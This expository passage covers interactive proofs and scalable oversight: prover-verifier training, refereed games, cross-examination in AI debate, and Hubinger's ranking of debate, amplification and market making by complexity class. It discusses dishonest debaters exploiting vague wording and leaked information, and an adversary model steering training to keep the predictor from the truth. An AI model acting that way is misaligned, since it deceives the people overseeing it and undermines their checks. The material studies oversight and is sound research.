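Model checking is a good example. A model checker decides whether a formal description of a machine satisfies a specification, for instance that a lift can always get back to the ground floor. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, built one that proves its answers interactively. The program solves the problem and records its steps. The verifier then questions it about that record, using a protocol based on the ideas behind IP = PSPACE. The protocol encodes "or" as $x+y-xy$, as in the example above, but works modulo $2^{61}-1$.

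In the experiments, a false result would have had at most about one chance in four million of passing. The verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds, although the prover could take up to 15 minutes. Proving an answer took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as finding it. The main slowdown was in finding the answer, which was on average 5.84 times slower than with the ordinary model checker NuSMV.

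Czerner and colleagues imagine a customer with a small computer who sends a problem to a powerful server that may be dishonest. For a debate, the customer would have to find a second server able to solve the same problem and willing to oppose the first. Neither method would detect an incorrect description of the lift.

### Training models to prove their answers

Knowing that a language model is right 90% of the time doesn't tell its user whether a particular answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to convince a fixed verifier program of each answer. Soundness is worst-case, since the verifier rejects wrong answers from any model on any question, but the model's ability to prove its right answers is guaranteed only on average over typical questions.

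They tested this on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, a model can supply the numbers −1 and 1. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 12 and 18 and that $12\cdot(-1)+18\cdot 1=6$. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 must also divide the left-hand side, so it can't be larger than 6. Amit and colleagues trained small models with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

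| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reward for each accepted proof | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Giving correct answers turned out to be much easier than proving them correct. The experiment also used only a small part of the theory, because the verifier asks no questions and only checks a certificate, as in NP. Each skill needs its own trained model. The paper appeared at NeurIPS as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). By then, large models were widely trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which Amit and colleagues describe as an implementation of their reward method.

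Many tasks have no verifier program. In a prover–verifier game, which Anil and others introduced in 2021, the verifier is a second model that learns along with the prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) proves that the right kind of equilibrium in a multi-round version of this game is a valid interactive proof. Training doesn't necessarily find that equilibrium.

Hammond and Adam-Day also compared one prover with two. On small graphs, in a problem related to the railway problem, a verifier questioning one prover learned to classify almost perfectly, while debate brought no improvement. They attribute this to the task, which has a simple solution if the verifier can ask questions. When GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether programs contained a bug, with GPT-4o as the prover, questioning one prover raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, and debate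 raised it by less. A change in the training method then greatly improved the lone verifier, so part of the earlier gain probably came from how they had first trained the lone verifier. With the new method, debate did particularly well at reducing the number of programs that the verifier got wrong every time.

Training a prover to be checkable can make it less accurate. Kirchner and others found in 2024 that a model trained in a prover-verifier game solved 60% of school mathematics problems in a test set, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. The pair reached 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while a single model trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%. They did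 not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

None of the formal guarantee holds for untrained language models. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend answers to graduate-level science questions against challenges from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the original answer on 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right, about 30 percentage points more than on the remaining questions. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the answers accepted in some weaker pairs were no more reliable than the rejected ones, or even less reliable. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that knew too little about the subject to challenge the prover.

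## Choosing what the players may see: refereed games and cross-examination

In the debates so far, both debaters read everything written. A judge could instead question each debater in private, which raises the class from PSPACE to EXP, or question several copies of one debater that do not hear one another's answers, which raises it to NEXP. Both EXP and NEXP are known to contain problems that a polynomial-time judge cannot solve alone, but this is not known for PSPACE. The extra power depends on the judge keeping its secrets and keeping the players apart.

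### One truthful adviser among liars

*The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) considers a verifier who consults a truthful, all-powerful adviser over an unreliable channel. A saboteur can block or alter the messages. Some arrive intact, but the verifier cannot tell which. This is much the same problem as consulting several advisers when at least one is truthful. The paper gives the example of a judge with little time who hears two lawyers, both of whom know the case thoroughly.

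When two advisers disagree about a PSPACE question, the verifier has them play a game over it, as in debate. With ten advisers, it picks two who disagree, discards the loser and repeats, so nine games are enough. This is harder when messages are anonymous, because a liar can make the correct claim and then discredit it with bad moves. Feige and colleagues solved this with a protocol that follows a limited table of positions at once and still covers all of PSPACE.

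They also proved that if everyone hears every message, the verifier cannot get beyond PSPACE, even if it tosses coins in secret. The proof is again a search through all transcripts, averaging over the coins as for IP. It assumes that in each round the liar hears the truthful adviser before replying. If the verifier knew that the truthful adviser always spoke last, it could decide any question. The liar would send a bit, and the truthful adviser would repeat it if the answer was no and send the opposite bit if the answer was yes. The verifier would then check whether the two bits differed. Nobody running a real debate knows that the honest side spoke last, but the trick shows that a small assumption about who hears what can greatly change what the verifier can decide.

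Feige and colleagues left open whether private channels combined with secret coins would take the verifier beyond PSPACE.

### Why hidden information makes a game harder to solve

The private version is now called a refereed game. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) describes an efficient verifier who exchanges private messages with two unlimited provers, one arguing for yes and the other for no, where the prover who is right follows the protocol. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian settled the open question in 1997. Refereed games with one round, in which the verifier sends each prover a question and each replies, decide exactly PSPACE, and those with polynomially many rounds decide exactly EXP.

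A small card game shows how private information changes play. Alice and Bob each put one coin in the pot. Alice gets a high or a low card with equal probability, and Bob can't see it. She can fold and lose her coin, or raise by adding another. If she raises, Bob can fold and lose his coin, or call by adding another. If he calls, Alice wins the pot with a high card and loses it with a low one. Alice should always raise with a high card, but she has to decide how often to bluff with a low one.

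| Alice bluffs | Average gain if Bob always calls | Average gain if Bob always folds | Gain she can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| one time in three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| always | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If Bob could see the card, a program could solve the game for each card separately and reuse the same memory, as in the search through a debate. When the card is hidden, Bob has to respond to a raise in the same way whichever card Alice holds. Whether Alice gains by bluffing with one card therefore depends on what she does with the other, so the program has to solve both branches together. In a refereed game with many rounds, hidden messages can link exponentially many branches.

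Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that finds the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, if the players remember everything they have seen and done. The tree of a refereed game has exponential size, so the algorithm takes exponential time, and every problem that refereed games can decide is in EXP.

For a single round, polynomial memory is enough. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) explains a modern proof. The algorithm starts with arbitrary strategies and repeatedly gives more weight to the answers that would have done better. The number of adjustments grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so it stays polynomial. A program can recompute each weight as needed instead of storing them all. An approximate result is enough because, as in IP, the probability of acceptance differs clearly between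 yes and no instances. Finding the exact value of such a game is EXP-complete, as *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* notes. Gutoski listed the class for a fixed number of turns above two as an open question.

### How a judge can use private questions

To cover PSPACE in one round, the verifier has to compress a long protocol such as sum-check. It cannot send a prover all its random points at once, because a liar who knows the next point can choose a false polynomial that happens to be right there. With two provers it can split the information:

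1. The verifier secretly draws all the random points, say ten, and picks a stage at random.
2. It sends one prover the points before that stage, and the other prover the same points plus one more. A coin decides who gets the longer list.
3. Each prover replies with the polynomial it would send next in sum-check.
4. If the replies fit together, the verifier picks the winner by tossing a coin. If they clash, it rules for the prover with the longer list.

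A liar that has no points yet must send a false polynomial, because a true one would contradict its claim. Once it has all ten points, it gains nothing by lying, because the verifier can evaluate the formula at those points itself. Suppose it lies when it has three or fewer points and tells the truth when it has more.

| | Liar has the shorter list | Liar has the longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Points the liar may have | 0 to 9 | 1 to 10 |
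| Cases in which the replies clash | 4 | 3 |
| Winner after a clash | the honest prover | the liar |

Across 20 equally likely cases, the honest prover wins one more clash than the liar, so it wins 52.5% of the time, ignoring the small chance that a false polynomial gives the right value at the extra point. Any other pattern of lies gives the honest prover at least the same advantage. The verifier can run several thousand copies of the test at once, still in one round, and decide by majority.

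Kol and Raz make it easier to see why EXP needs more rounds. They treat a computation as a circuit with $s$ gates and depth $d$, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. With $r$ rounds, their protocol exchanges about

$$d^{1/r}\cdot(\log s)^{c}$$

bits for some fixed $c$. A PSPACE computation fits into a circuit of exponential size but polynomial depth, so one round is enough. An exponential-time computation may need a depth of $2^{100}$, for example, and a single round would then take more than $2^{100}$ bits. With 100 rounds, the first factor falls to 2.

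The same protocols are useful for ordinary computations. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum proposed *refereed delegation*, in which a customer sends a task to two or more cloud providers and can trust the result if at least one of them is reliable. Their halving protocol, the forerunner of Verde, works without private messages. Kol and Raz credit them with independently finding a result similar to Kol and Raz's one-round protocol. Kol and Raz also compare the two-cloud approach with an earlier protocol for a single cloud, in which the numbers of rounds and bits both grow in proportion to the depth. If the depth is a million, two rival clouds using two rounds reduce that factor in the number of bits to a thousand. The customer can do far less work than the computation requires, but still has to read the input.

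### Reading a few bits of a debate

Secrecy can also reduce how much the judge must read. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, describe a voter too busy to follow a debate between two candidates, who hears only a few random sound bites. If the candidates use the right format, the voter can still tell with near certainty who won. In their model, the debaters see all of each other's statements but do not know which bits the judge will read. A judge who tosses a number of coins proportional to $\log n$ and reads a constant number of bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

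The proof begins with a judge who reads a few whole statements. The debaters argue about a quantified Boolean formula with $n$ variables. Instead of a single move, each statement contains a tree of the debater's moves in reply to every challenge so far. The last two statements have one path in common. If that path sets all the variables, the judge evaluates the formula on it. If it stops short, somebody has been stalling or changing their story, so the judge picks an earlier pair of statements at random and checks whether they fit the final ones. A dishonest yes debater can pass this check in at most $n-1$ rounds. With $g$ rounds in total, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most

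$$\frac{2(n-1)}{g-3}$$

For 100 variables and 20,000 rounds, this is just under 1%. If the right answer is yes and the yes debater plays correctly, the judge is never wrong.

Condon and colleagues then have the judge read single bits instead of whole statements. The debaters write their statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads any difference between two messages over many bits. At the end, the yes debater adds proofs that the judge would have accepted the decoded debate. These are probabilistically checkable proofs, certificates written so that reading a few randomly chosen bits exposes most false ones. A single bit may mean nothing to a person, so the format suits programs better than human judges.

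A judge who flips no coins can decide only problems in P when reading a constant number of bits, but can decide the problems in the polynomial hierarchy when reading a constant number of whole statements.

### Provers in separate rooms

Two provers can be useful even if both want the same verdict, as long as they cannot talk to each other. Ben-Or and others introduced this model in 1988, and it defines the class MIP. Babai, Fortnow and Lund later proved that MIP = NEXP.

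Two provers claim that three colours are enough for the huge map from the definition of NEXP, where a short program computes which countries share a border. The verifier asks one prover for the colour of a country and the other for the colour of a neighbour. Since neither hears the other's question, they have to answer from a plan made in advance. But a plan for $2^{100}$ countries could give neighbours the same colour at just one border, and a random check would almost never find it.

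The algebra of sum-check solves this problem. The verifier requires the provers to extend the colouring to a low-degree polynomial, and has one prover use sum-check to show that there are no bad borders. To finish the check, the verifier needs the polynomial's values at a few random points, which it gets from the other prover. A single prover could invent values to fit its earlier lies, but the second prover can't do this because it doesn't know what the first has said. The verifier must also test that the second prover's answers come from a single low-degree polynomial.

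Gutoski discusses how much separation this requires. Suppose each prover gets a question, 0 or 1, and gives a random-looking yes or no, but their answers differ exactly when both questions are 1. Neither answer alone reveals anything about the other prover's question, yet the provers cannot produce this pattern every time by planning in advance. Strategies of this kind are called no-signaling. If the provers may use them, two-prover proofs with one question and one answer each decide only the problems in PSPACE. A judge therefore needs more than a guarantee that the provers exchange no messages.

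### Cross-examining copies of a debater

A debater with no memory of earlier questions is much like provers in separate rooms. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) studied such players in competition in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*. The class of problems these games can decide is NEXP if only the player arguing for yes forgets, and coNEXP (the same problems with yes and no exchanged) if only the player arguing for no forgets.

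The idea entered AI debate because of a practical problem. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles before judges who didn't know the subject. Dishonest debaters often escaped refutation by being vague. In one debate, about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked, and explaining the switch took more time than the judge had.

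Barnes and colleagues therefore let a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it wrote the disputed text, so the copy knows nothing of what came later. The debater can ask several copies the same question and show the judge the most useful answer. The vague debater then either picks a meaning, so that one step fails, or gives contradictory answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the word "cross-examination", but for a debate in which one side writes out a computation and the other points to a single wrong step.

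A small map shows what the copies add. Five countries surround a lake, each bordering the next, and Alice falsely claims that two colours are enough. If Bob asks Alice herself about any two neighbours, she answers "red" and "blue". Copies that don't hear one another must follow a fixed colouring. If the colours alternate around the lake, starting with red, the first and fifth countries are both red, although they are neighbours. Bob asks one copy about the first country and another about the fifth, and both answer "red".

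The same idea proves that cross-examination can decide every problem in NEXP. Deciding whether three colours are enough for the huge map is NEXP-complete, so a protocol for this question can be used to decide every other problem in the class.

1. Alice claims that three colours are enough.
2. Bob names two countries that share a border, or one country twice.
3. Twenty fresh copies of Alice each give the colour of the first country, and twenty others give the colour of the second. Each copy hears only its own question.
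4. Alice loses if two copies gave one country different colours, or if the two neighbours have the same colour. Otherwise she wins. The judge runs the short program to check that the countries share a border.

*If the claim is true*, Alice picks a valid colouring in advance, such as the first in alphabetical order, and every copy answers from it, so Bob can't produce a contradiction.

*If the claim is false*, Bob looks at how the copies would answer. Suppose first that for some country, no colour comes up more than half the time. He names that country, and the probability that twenty copies all agree is at most $2^{-19}$. Now suppose that every country has a colour that comes up more than half the time. These colours make up a complete colouring, and since the claim is false, two neighbours have the same colour. Bob names those two. The probability that the shared colour fails to appear in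 either set of twenty answers is at most $2\cdot 2^{-20}=2^{-19}$, or about one in 500,000. ∎

The colouring is exponentially long and nobody writes it down, but Alice is still bound to it, and the judge needs to see only two places in it. Cross-examination also repairs the midpoint debate when a program uses too much memory for Alice to write down the midpoint, because Bob can ask copies of Alice about single memory cells instead.

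The proof relies on Bob knowing how Alice's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by having two copies of the same system debate each other, so each knows everything the other knows. If Alice's copies shared a secret random number, they could use it to choose where to hide the bad border. Every copy would follow the same colouring, but Bob wouldn't know which one. The MIP protocol doesn't have this weakness, because the verifier's random algebraic test works against any plan.

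In training, this rewards a dishonest debater for being unpredictable to its opponent but predictable to its own copies. Barnes and colleagues compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and no team can coordinate in secret. They think the game has no equilibrium, so training may not converge. The proof also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the version for efficient debaters is a separate problem.

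When the judge can cross-examine both debaters, debate can decide at least every problem in NEXP. The game then resembles one between two teams of separated provers. Gutoski reports that such games can decide at least every problem solvable in exponential time with the help of a solver for NP problems, a class that includes both NEXP and coNEXP.

### When the secrecy fails

A leak is hard to spot in a transcript because it makes a liar's answers more consistent. Whoever runs the protocol can test for leaks by planting false claims with known flaws. If players start winning with those claims, they may be getting information they shouldn't have.

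Separation is especially hard with people, who can't be copied. Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two, with one partner from each team waiting outside. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and Alice's team wins if he can tell which answer came from Bob's partner. They had not tested this version. A reader pointed out in a comment that a team can make a challenge just to let its second member read the debate.

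The last column of the table gives the class that remains if the players learn everything and the judge, knowing this, switches to the best protocol still available. A judge who doesn't know about the leak may accept false claims.

| Model | What the players see | Who has to be honest | Class | Class after a full leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | every message | the debater on the correct side | PSPACE | PSPACE; there is nothing to leak |
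| Probabilistically checkable debate | every statement, but not which bits the judge will read | the debater on the correct side | PSPACE | roughly P, if the judge still reads only a few bits |
| Refereed game, one round | their own question | the prover on the correct side | PSPACE | PSPACE, but with more rounds |
| Refereed game, polynomially many rounds | their own messages | the prover on the correct side | EXP | PSPACE |
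| Refereed delegation | their own messages, or everything in the halving version | at least one provider | P, with less work for the customer | P, using the halving version |
| Cooperating provers | their own questions | nobody | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Cross-examination of the yes debater | each copy sees the debate up to the moment of copying, and its own question | the debater on the correct side, who must also be able to predict the copies' answers | NEXP | PSPACE |

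## Ranking oversight proposals by the class they reach

Debate is one of several proposals for scalable oversight. In his post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compared these proposals by applying the method that Irving and colleagues had used for debate to the others. He modelled the person as a polynomial-time program $H$, assumed that training always finds an optimal model $M$, and asked which problems $M$ then solves. Six days later he published a second post, which raised the complexity class that several of the proposals reach.

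In this version of reaching a class, the trained model's answer takes the place of the judge's verdict:

$$\forall L \in \mathcal{C}\;\; \exists H\;\; \forall M \text{ optimal for } H\;\; \forall q: \quad M(q)=\text{yes} \iff q \in L$$

$H$ is the strategy the person uses during training to decide which questions to ask, which arguments to accept and how to score answers. $H$ may consult $M$, and each consultation counts as one step, however long $M$ needs to find the answer. $M$'s answers have to be right only if $M$ is optimal, and the person doesn't have to be able to check them.

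### Five ways to train a model

The simplest scheme is imitation, in which the model learns to copy the person's answers. If the person is treated as a polynomial-time program, an optimal copy solves exactly the same problems, so imitation stays within P.

Amplification gives the person copies of the current model as assistants. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs less, puts each to a copy of the model and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Its first answers are random, so the person initially works without its help. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns to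 answer too.

If the model learns to imitate the assisted person perfectly, then

$$M(q) = H(q, M)$$

for every question $q$. Paul Christiano named this limit HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes it as a massive tree of people who consult one another. Reaching it exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

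In approval-based amplification, the model proposes an answer, the person rates it with the model's help, and training maximises the rating. The limit of this process is generally not HCH, because the tree contains models trained for approval as well as people. Such a model may produce ideas that no person would have had, or ideas that only sound good.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In one of their examples, a user trains a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so other models summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. The user has trained these assistants in the same way, on tasks that are easier to judge. Together, the assistants have to check everything that matters. If none of them checks for plagiarism, for example, the writing model may learn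 to plagiarise.

Hubinger's own proposal, *AI safety via market making*, trains a model $M$ to predict what a person will believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, looks for an argument that will move the person away from the prediction. Suppose $M$ predicts that the person will end up 80% confident that a bridge is safe. The adversary produces an inspection report that lowers the person's confidence to 30%. After $M$ adjusts its prediction, the adversary points out that the report is older than the last repair. This continues until $M$'s prediction stops changing, which suggests that no remaining argument would change the person's mind. $M$ acts like a market maker who sets a price, and the adversary like a trader who profits by moving it. The developers then keep $M$ and discard the adversary.

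### Amplification and PSPACE

Hubinger's first proof is about *weak HCH*, in which people and models exchange only ordinary text. Because $H$ runs in polynomial time, every message it writes has polynomial length. Let $T$ be a program that decides a problem using polynomial memory. The person follows these rules:

1. Given the original question, ask the model what verdict $T$ reaches from its starting configuration, and repeat the answer.
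2. Given a question about some other configuration, carry out one step of $T$.
3. If $T$ has now reached a verdict, report it.
4. Otherwise, ask the model about the new configuration and repeat the answer.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps $T$ has left. With one step left, the person sees the verdict directly. With more, the person asks about a configuration that is one step closer to the end, and the model's answer to that question is correct by the induction hypothesis. Every question fits into a message of polynomial length because the configuration does. ∎

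This chain of consultations is as long as the run of $T$, which may be exponential. A branching tree is much shallower. To find where $T$ will be $2^i$ steps after configuration $C$, the person can first ask where it will be after $2^{i-1}$ steps, get the answer $E$, and then ask where it will be $2^{i-1}$ steps after $E$. A run of $2^{100}$ steps then needs 100 levels, and each person in the tree asks at most two questions. The midpoint debate splits the run in the same way, but only the half Bob picks is examined.

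Christiano and colleagues trained a small model on a task of this form, in which a rule sends each of 64 items to another and the model has to say where an item ends up after up to 64 applications of the rule. They replaced the person with a program that breaks the task up by halving. The model learned this task and four others almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Training took 6,000 to 24,000 consultations with the program per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. Because the program's method was fixed in advance, the experiment doesn't show whether people can break up realistic tasks.

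With polynomially many levels, weak HCH decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. It can't decide harder ones because a program can search the tree one branch at a time in polynomial space, just as it can search a debate. Irving and colleagues therefore expected amplification and debate to have similar power. Amplification corresponds to the definition of PSPACE by recursion of polynomial depth, and debate corresponds to its definition by games of polynomial length.

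### One memory cell at a time

The first proof puts the whole memory of $T$ into every question, so it works only if the size of that memory is polynomial. A commenter on Hubinger's post sketched a way around this, and Hubinger, who had been working on a similar proof, published his version in the second post. In that version, the person asks about a single memory cell at a single time.

Recall the table that records the run of an exponential-time program, with one row for each step and one column for each cell. Every entry depends on only a few neighbouring entries in the row above. For a run of $2^{100}$ steps, a row number and a column number take only about a hundred bits each. The person proceeds as follows:

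1. Given the original question, work out a time by which $T$ must have stopped, and ask the model for the verdict in that row.
2. Given a question about one entry, ask the model for the neighbouring entries in the row above and apply the rule of $T$.
3. Given a question about the top row, read the answer off the original question.

The top row is correct because the person fills it in directly. If one row is correct, so is the next. Every entry is therefore correct, and weak HCH reaches EXP.

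The tree behind this argument is $2^{100}$ levels deep, and a debate before a polynomial-time judge can't last that many turns. Amplification seems to avoid working through every level because its definition starts from a perfect model, which already answers questions about the last row correctly, but training would still have to get the earlier rows right first.

The proof that approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling reach EXP assumes a convenient scoring rule. The person works out what answer they would have given with the model's help, then scores the model by how close it came. The model with the best possible score satisfies $M(q)=H(q,M)$, which is HCH again. This scoring rule gives up the main attraction of both schemes, that judging an answer is easier than producing one. The proof doesn't cover a person who rates a novel by how good it is, or a model that exploits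 such ratings.

Hubinger credits Leike and colleagues with a proof that recursive reward modelling reaches NP. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, however, makes the comparison with NP for a user who judges without assistants. With one assistant, the model proposes $x$, the assistant responds with $y$, and the user judges both, as in a two-turn debate. Each further assistant adds a quantifier, so a fixed number of assistants corresponds to a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy.

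### Citing the model's own predictions

Hubinger and a critic disagreed about how market making would handle addition. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the person can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, Alice states the sums of both halves, Bob disputes one, and ten such rounds narrow the dispute to a single number. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, the critic argued that the adversary can't do this, because the person has no reason to believe its claim about half the list. The adversary would have to go through all 1,023 additions as a certificate for the person to check, so market making would reach only NP.

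Hubinger replied that the adversary can quote $M$'s other predictions. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and $M$ predicts a total of 20. The adversary points out that $M$ predicts 8 for the first pair and 9 for the second, and the person can check that 8 + 9 = 17. If the person listens only to arguments of this kind, the adversary can correct any wrong total as long as $M$ is right about shorter lists. It can correct a wrong prediction about a list of one number by pointing to the number. So the only stable predictions are the correct ones. The same reasoning applies to the entries of the table, which puts market making in EXP.

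The critic objected that this requires the person to trust $M$ on questions they can't check, even early in training, when many of $M$'s answers are wrong. The argument also needs every cited question to be simpler than the one before. Otherwise errors can support each other. For example, $M$ might give two wrong answers, 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8, and justify each from the other by valid algebra.

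Amplification has the same weakness. A person asked for 100 + 100 may ask someone else, "What is 2 × 100?" That person may turn it back into 100 + 100 and ask another, and so on until somebody guesses 150. HCH then has more than one possible limit, and the training process determines which one the model reaches. Hubinger agreed that people have to break questions into smaller ones, but he believes they can, at least in theory, do so for anything a program can compute. The critic doubted that real questions have a clear order from simple to difficult.

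In a debate, the opponent can point out a circular argument if the whole circle fits in the transcript, but in amplification each person sees only one step of the argument. Whoever runs amplification can look for circles by having people break up the same question in several ways and comparing the answers. Christiano and colleagues used a program in place of the person, and it returned a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent.

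### Pointers to texts too long to read

Weak HCH can't go beyond EXP if messages have a fixed polynomial length limit and every chain of questions ends. There are only exponentially many possible questions, so an exponential-time program can list them all and fill in the answers, starting with those that can be answered without asking further questions.

*Strong HCH* removes the length limit by allowing pointers. A pointer is a short label for another participant or for something the person doesn't have to read in full, such as a long document. In the notation of Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a person who messages agent @1 receives a reply and a new label, @2, for that agent as it is after the exchange. The person can then message either version or include the labels in messages to others.

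With pointers, the person can carry out any program, however much memory it uses. If the memory is pictured as a long strip of symbols, the person's note contains the program's current state, the symbol it is reading, a pointer to everything on the left and a pointer to everything on the right. To move right, the person follows the second pointer, which leads to the next symbol and a pointer to the rest. Each step takes the same small effort whether the strip has a thousand symbols or $2^{1000}$. The induction from the first proof then works for every program that eventually stops. Strong HCH therefore reaches R, the class of decidable problems, which are those that some program answers correctly in finite time. Market making reaches R in the same way if the adversary's arguments may contain pointers.

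R is much larger than NEXP. It contains problems that take more than exponential time, including some that take $2^{2^n}$ steps or more, but not the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

The person has to be sure that a pointer always leads to the same text, because they have never seen the whole text and might not notice if a model changed it between visits. Irving and colleagues make the same demand of debates about an enormous image, where the small parts that the debaters reveal must be genuine. Pointers keep the person's notes short, but a correct answer may depend on everything behind the pointers, so the model has to deal with inputs of unlimited length.

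### The corrected ranking

| Proposal | Class in the first post | Class after the correction | What the highest class depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | P | P | a perfect copy of the person |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE | optimal play over polynomially many turns |
| Amplification, weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP | correct answers to exponentially deep chains of questions |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP | the same, and a score for closeness to the person's own answer |
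| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP | the same as for approval-based amplification |
| Market making | EXP | EXP | a person who accepts the model's predictions as evidence |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP | copies that cannot coordinate their answers |
| Amplification, strong HCH | R | R | pointers that nobody can tamper with |
| Market making with pointers | R | R | both reliable pointers and trust in the model's predictions |

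Hubinger presents all of these as lower bounds, so a scheme may be stronger than its place in the table suggests. The correction moved three unchanged schemes from PSPACE to EXP within a week, because somebody thought of a better strategy for the person. For imitation and for debate with polynomially many turns, matching upper bounds rule out a higher placement.

The gap between debate and amplification is also uncertain, because nobody has proved that EXP is larger than PSPACE. It also depends on allowing amplification exponential depth while limiting the number of turns in a debate. If both schemes are limited to polynomially many levels or turns, they reach the same class. If debate has no turn limit, debaters with polynomial memory reach EXP as well.

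All the classes above NP depend on optimal models, so to get more than NP, the judge has to rely on training having worked. As Hubinger notes, debate falls to NP if the judge accepts only answers that they can verify for themselves. The other schemes do too, because any text that convinces a polynomial-time checker is a certificate, whoever wrote it.

### What happens short of the optimum

Even rare errors add up over the many steps of a deep tree, as they do with Bob's choices in the midpoint debate. This matters for Hubinger's argument for EXP, which needs chains that grow exponentially with the length of the question. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the program and its assistants were always a little less accurate on questions at one level than the model was one level below, because a correct answer needed several correct sub-answers. For recursive reward modelling, Leike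 and colleagues call it an open question whether errors build up or training can dampen them.

Market making may not have a stable optimum. In the critic's example, many coins are flipped and the question is how many landed heads. The person sees only the coins that the adversary reveals and assumes that half of the rest are heads. If $M$ always gives the true number at once, the adversary never moves the prediction and earns nothing. If the adversary reveals one random coin at a time, each coin moves the person's estimate by half a head, and the adversary earns a little every time. The adversary therefore does better by keeping $M$ from knowing the true number.

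Hubinger replied that the adversary has to be *myopic*, meaning that it must choose the best argument against the current $M$ without considering how its habits influence what $M$ learns. He proposed checking for this with tools that inspect the model's internal workings, but said it was still unclear whether this would work. The critic expected debate to converge more reliably because it is zero-sum. Someone running a market would notice this failure if the predictions kept changing, but a stable prediction could still be wrong, for instance if the adversary has persuaded the person to ignore all further arguments.

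### Is a very large class good news?

Hubinger hoped that the ranking would give some insight into how far beyond human ability each scheme could go. One reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* saw the large classes as a warning. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice.
2. The optimal models in these schemes would solve problems outside P.
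3. So nobody can build the optimal models.
4. The existing arguments that the schemes are safe are about optimal models, so they don't show that any model people can build is safe.

The second premise has been proven for schemes that reach EXP or more, but for debate it depends on the unproven belief that PSPACE is larger than P.

Hubinger accepted most of this. He agreed that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily carry over to real models, but he didn't think this counted against the schemes. He thought it meant researchers also needed guarantees that hold away from the optimum. Another reader compared the proofs to convergence proofs for reinforcement learning, whose assumptions never hold exactly. On this view, an algorithm that works under ideal conditions still deserves more trust than one without such a proof.

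The same reader rejected a literal reading of the first premise. A person can solve any SAT formula with fewer than ten conditions, even though SAT is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the length of the question, whereas people run into fixed limits. This reader also found the proof for debate more persuasive than Hubinger's. Debate should work in practice by narrowing a disagreement to one point, but nobody expects a trained model to answer questions about a transit system by simulating a computer cell by cell. Hubinger described his own proofs as something like analogies.

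The warning is right about step 4, and it applies to every scheme in the table except imitation. It gives no reason to prefer a scheme in PSPACE to one in R. But as the classes get higher, the strategies behind them require first exponential depth and then unlimited inputs, which nobody can supply, so the theorems for higher classes are often further from anything trainable.

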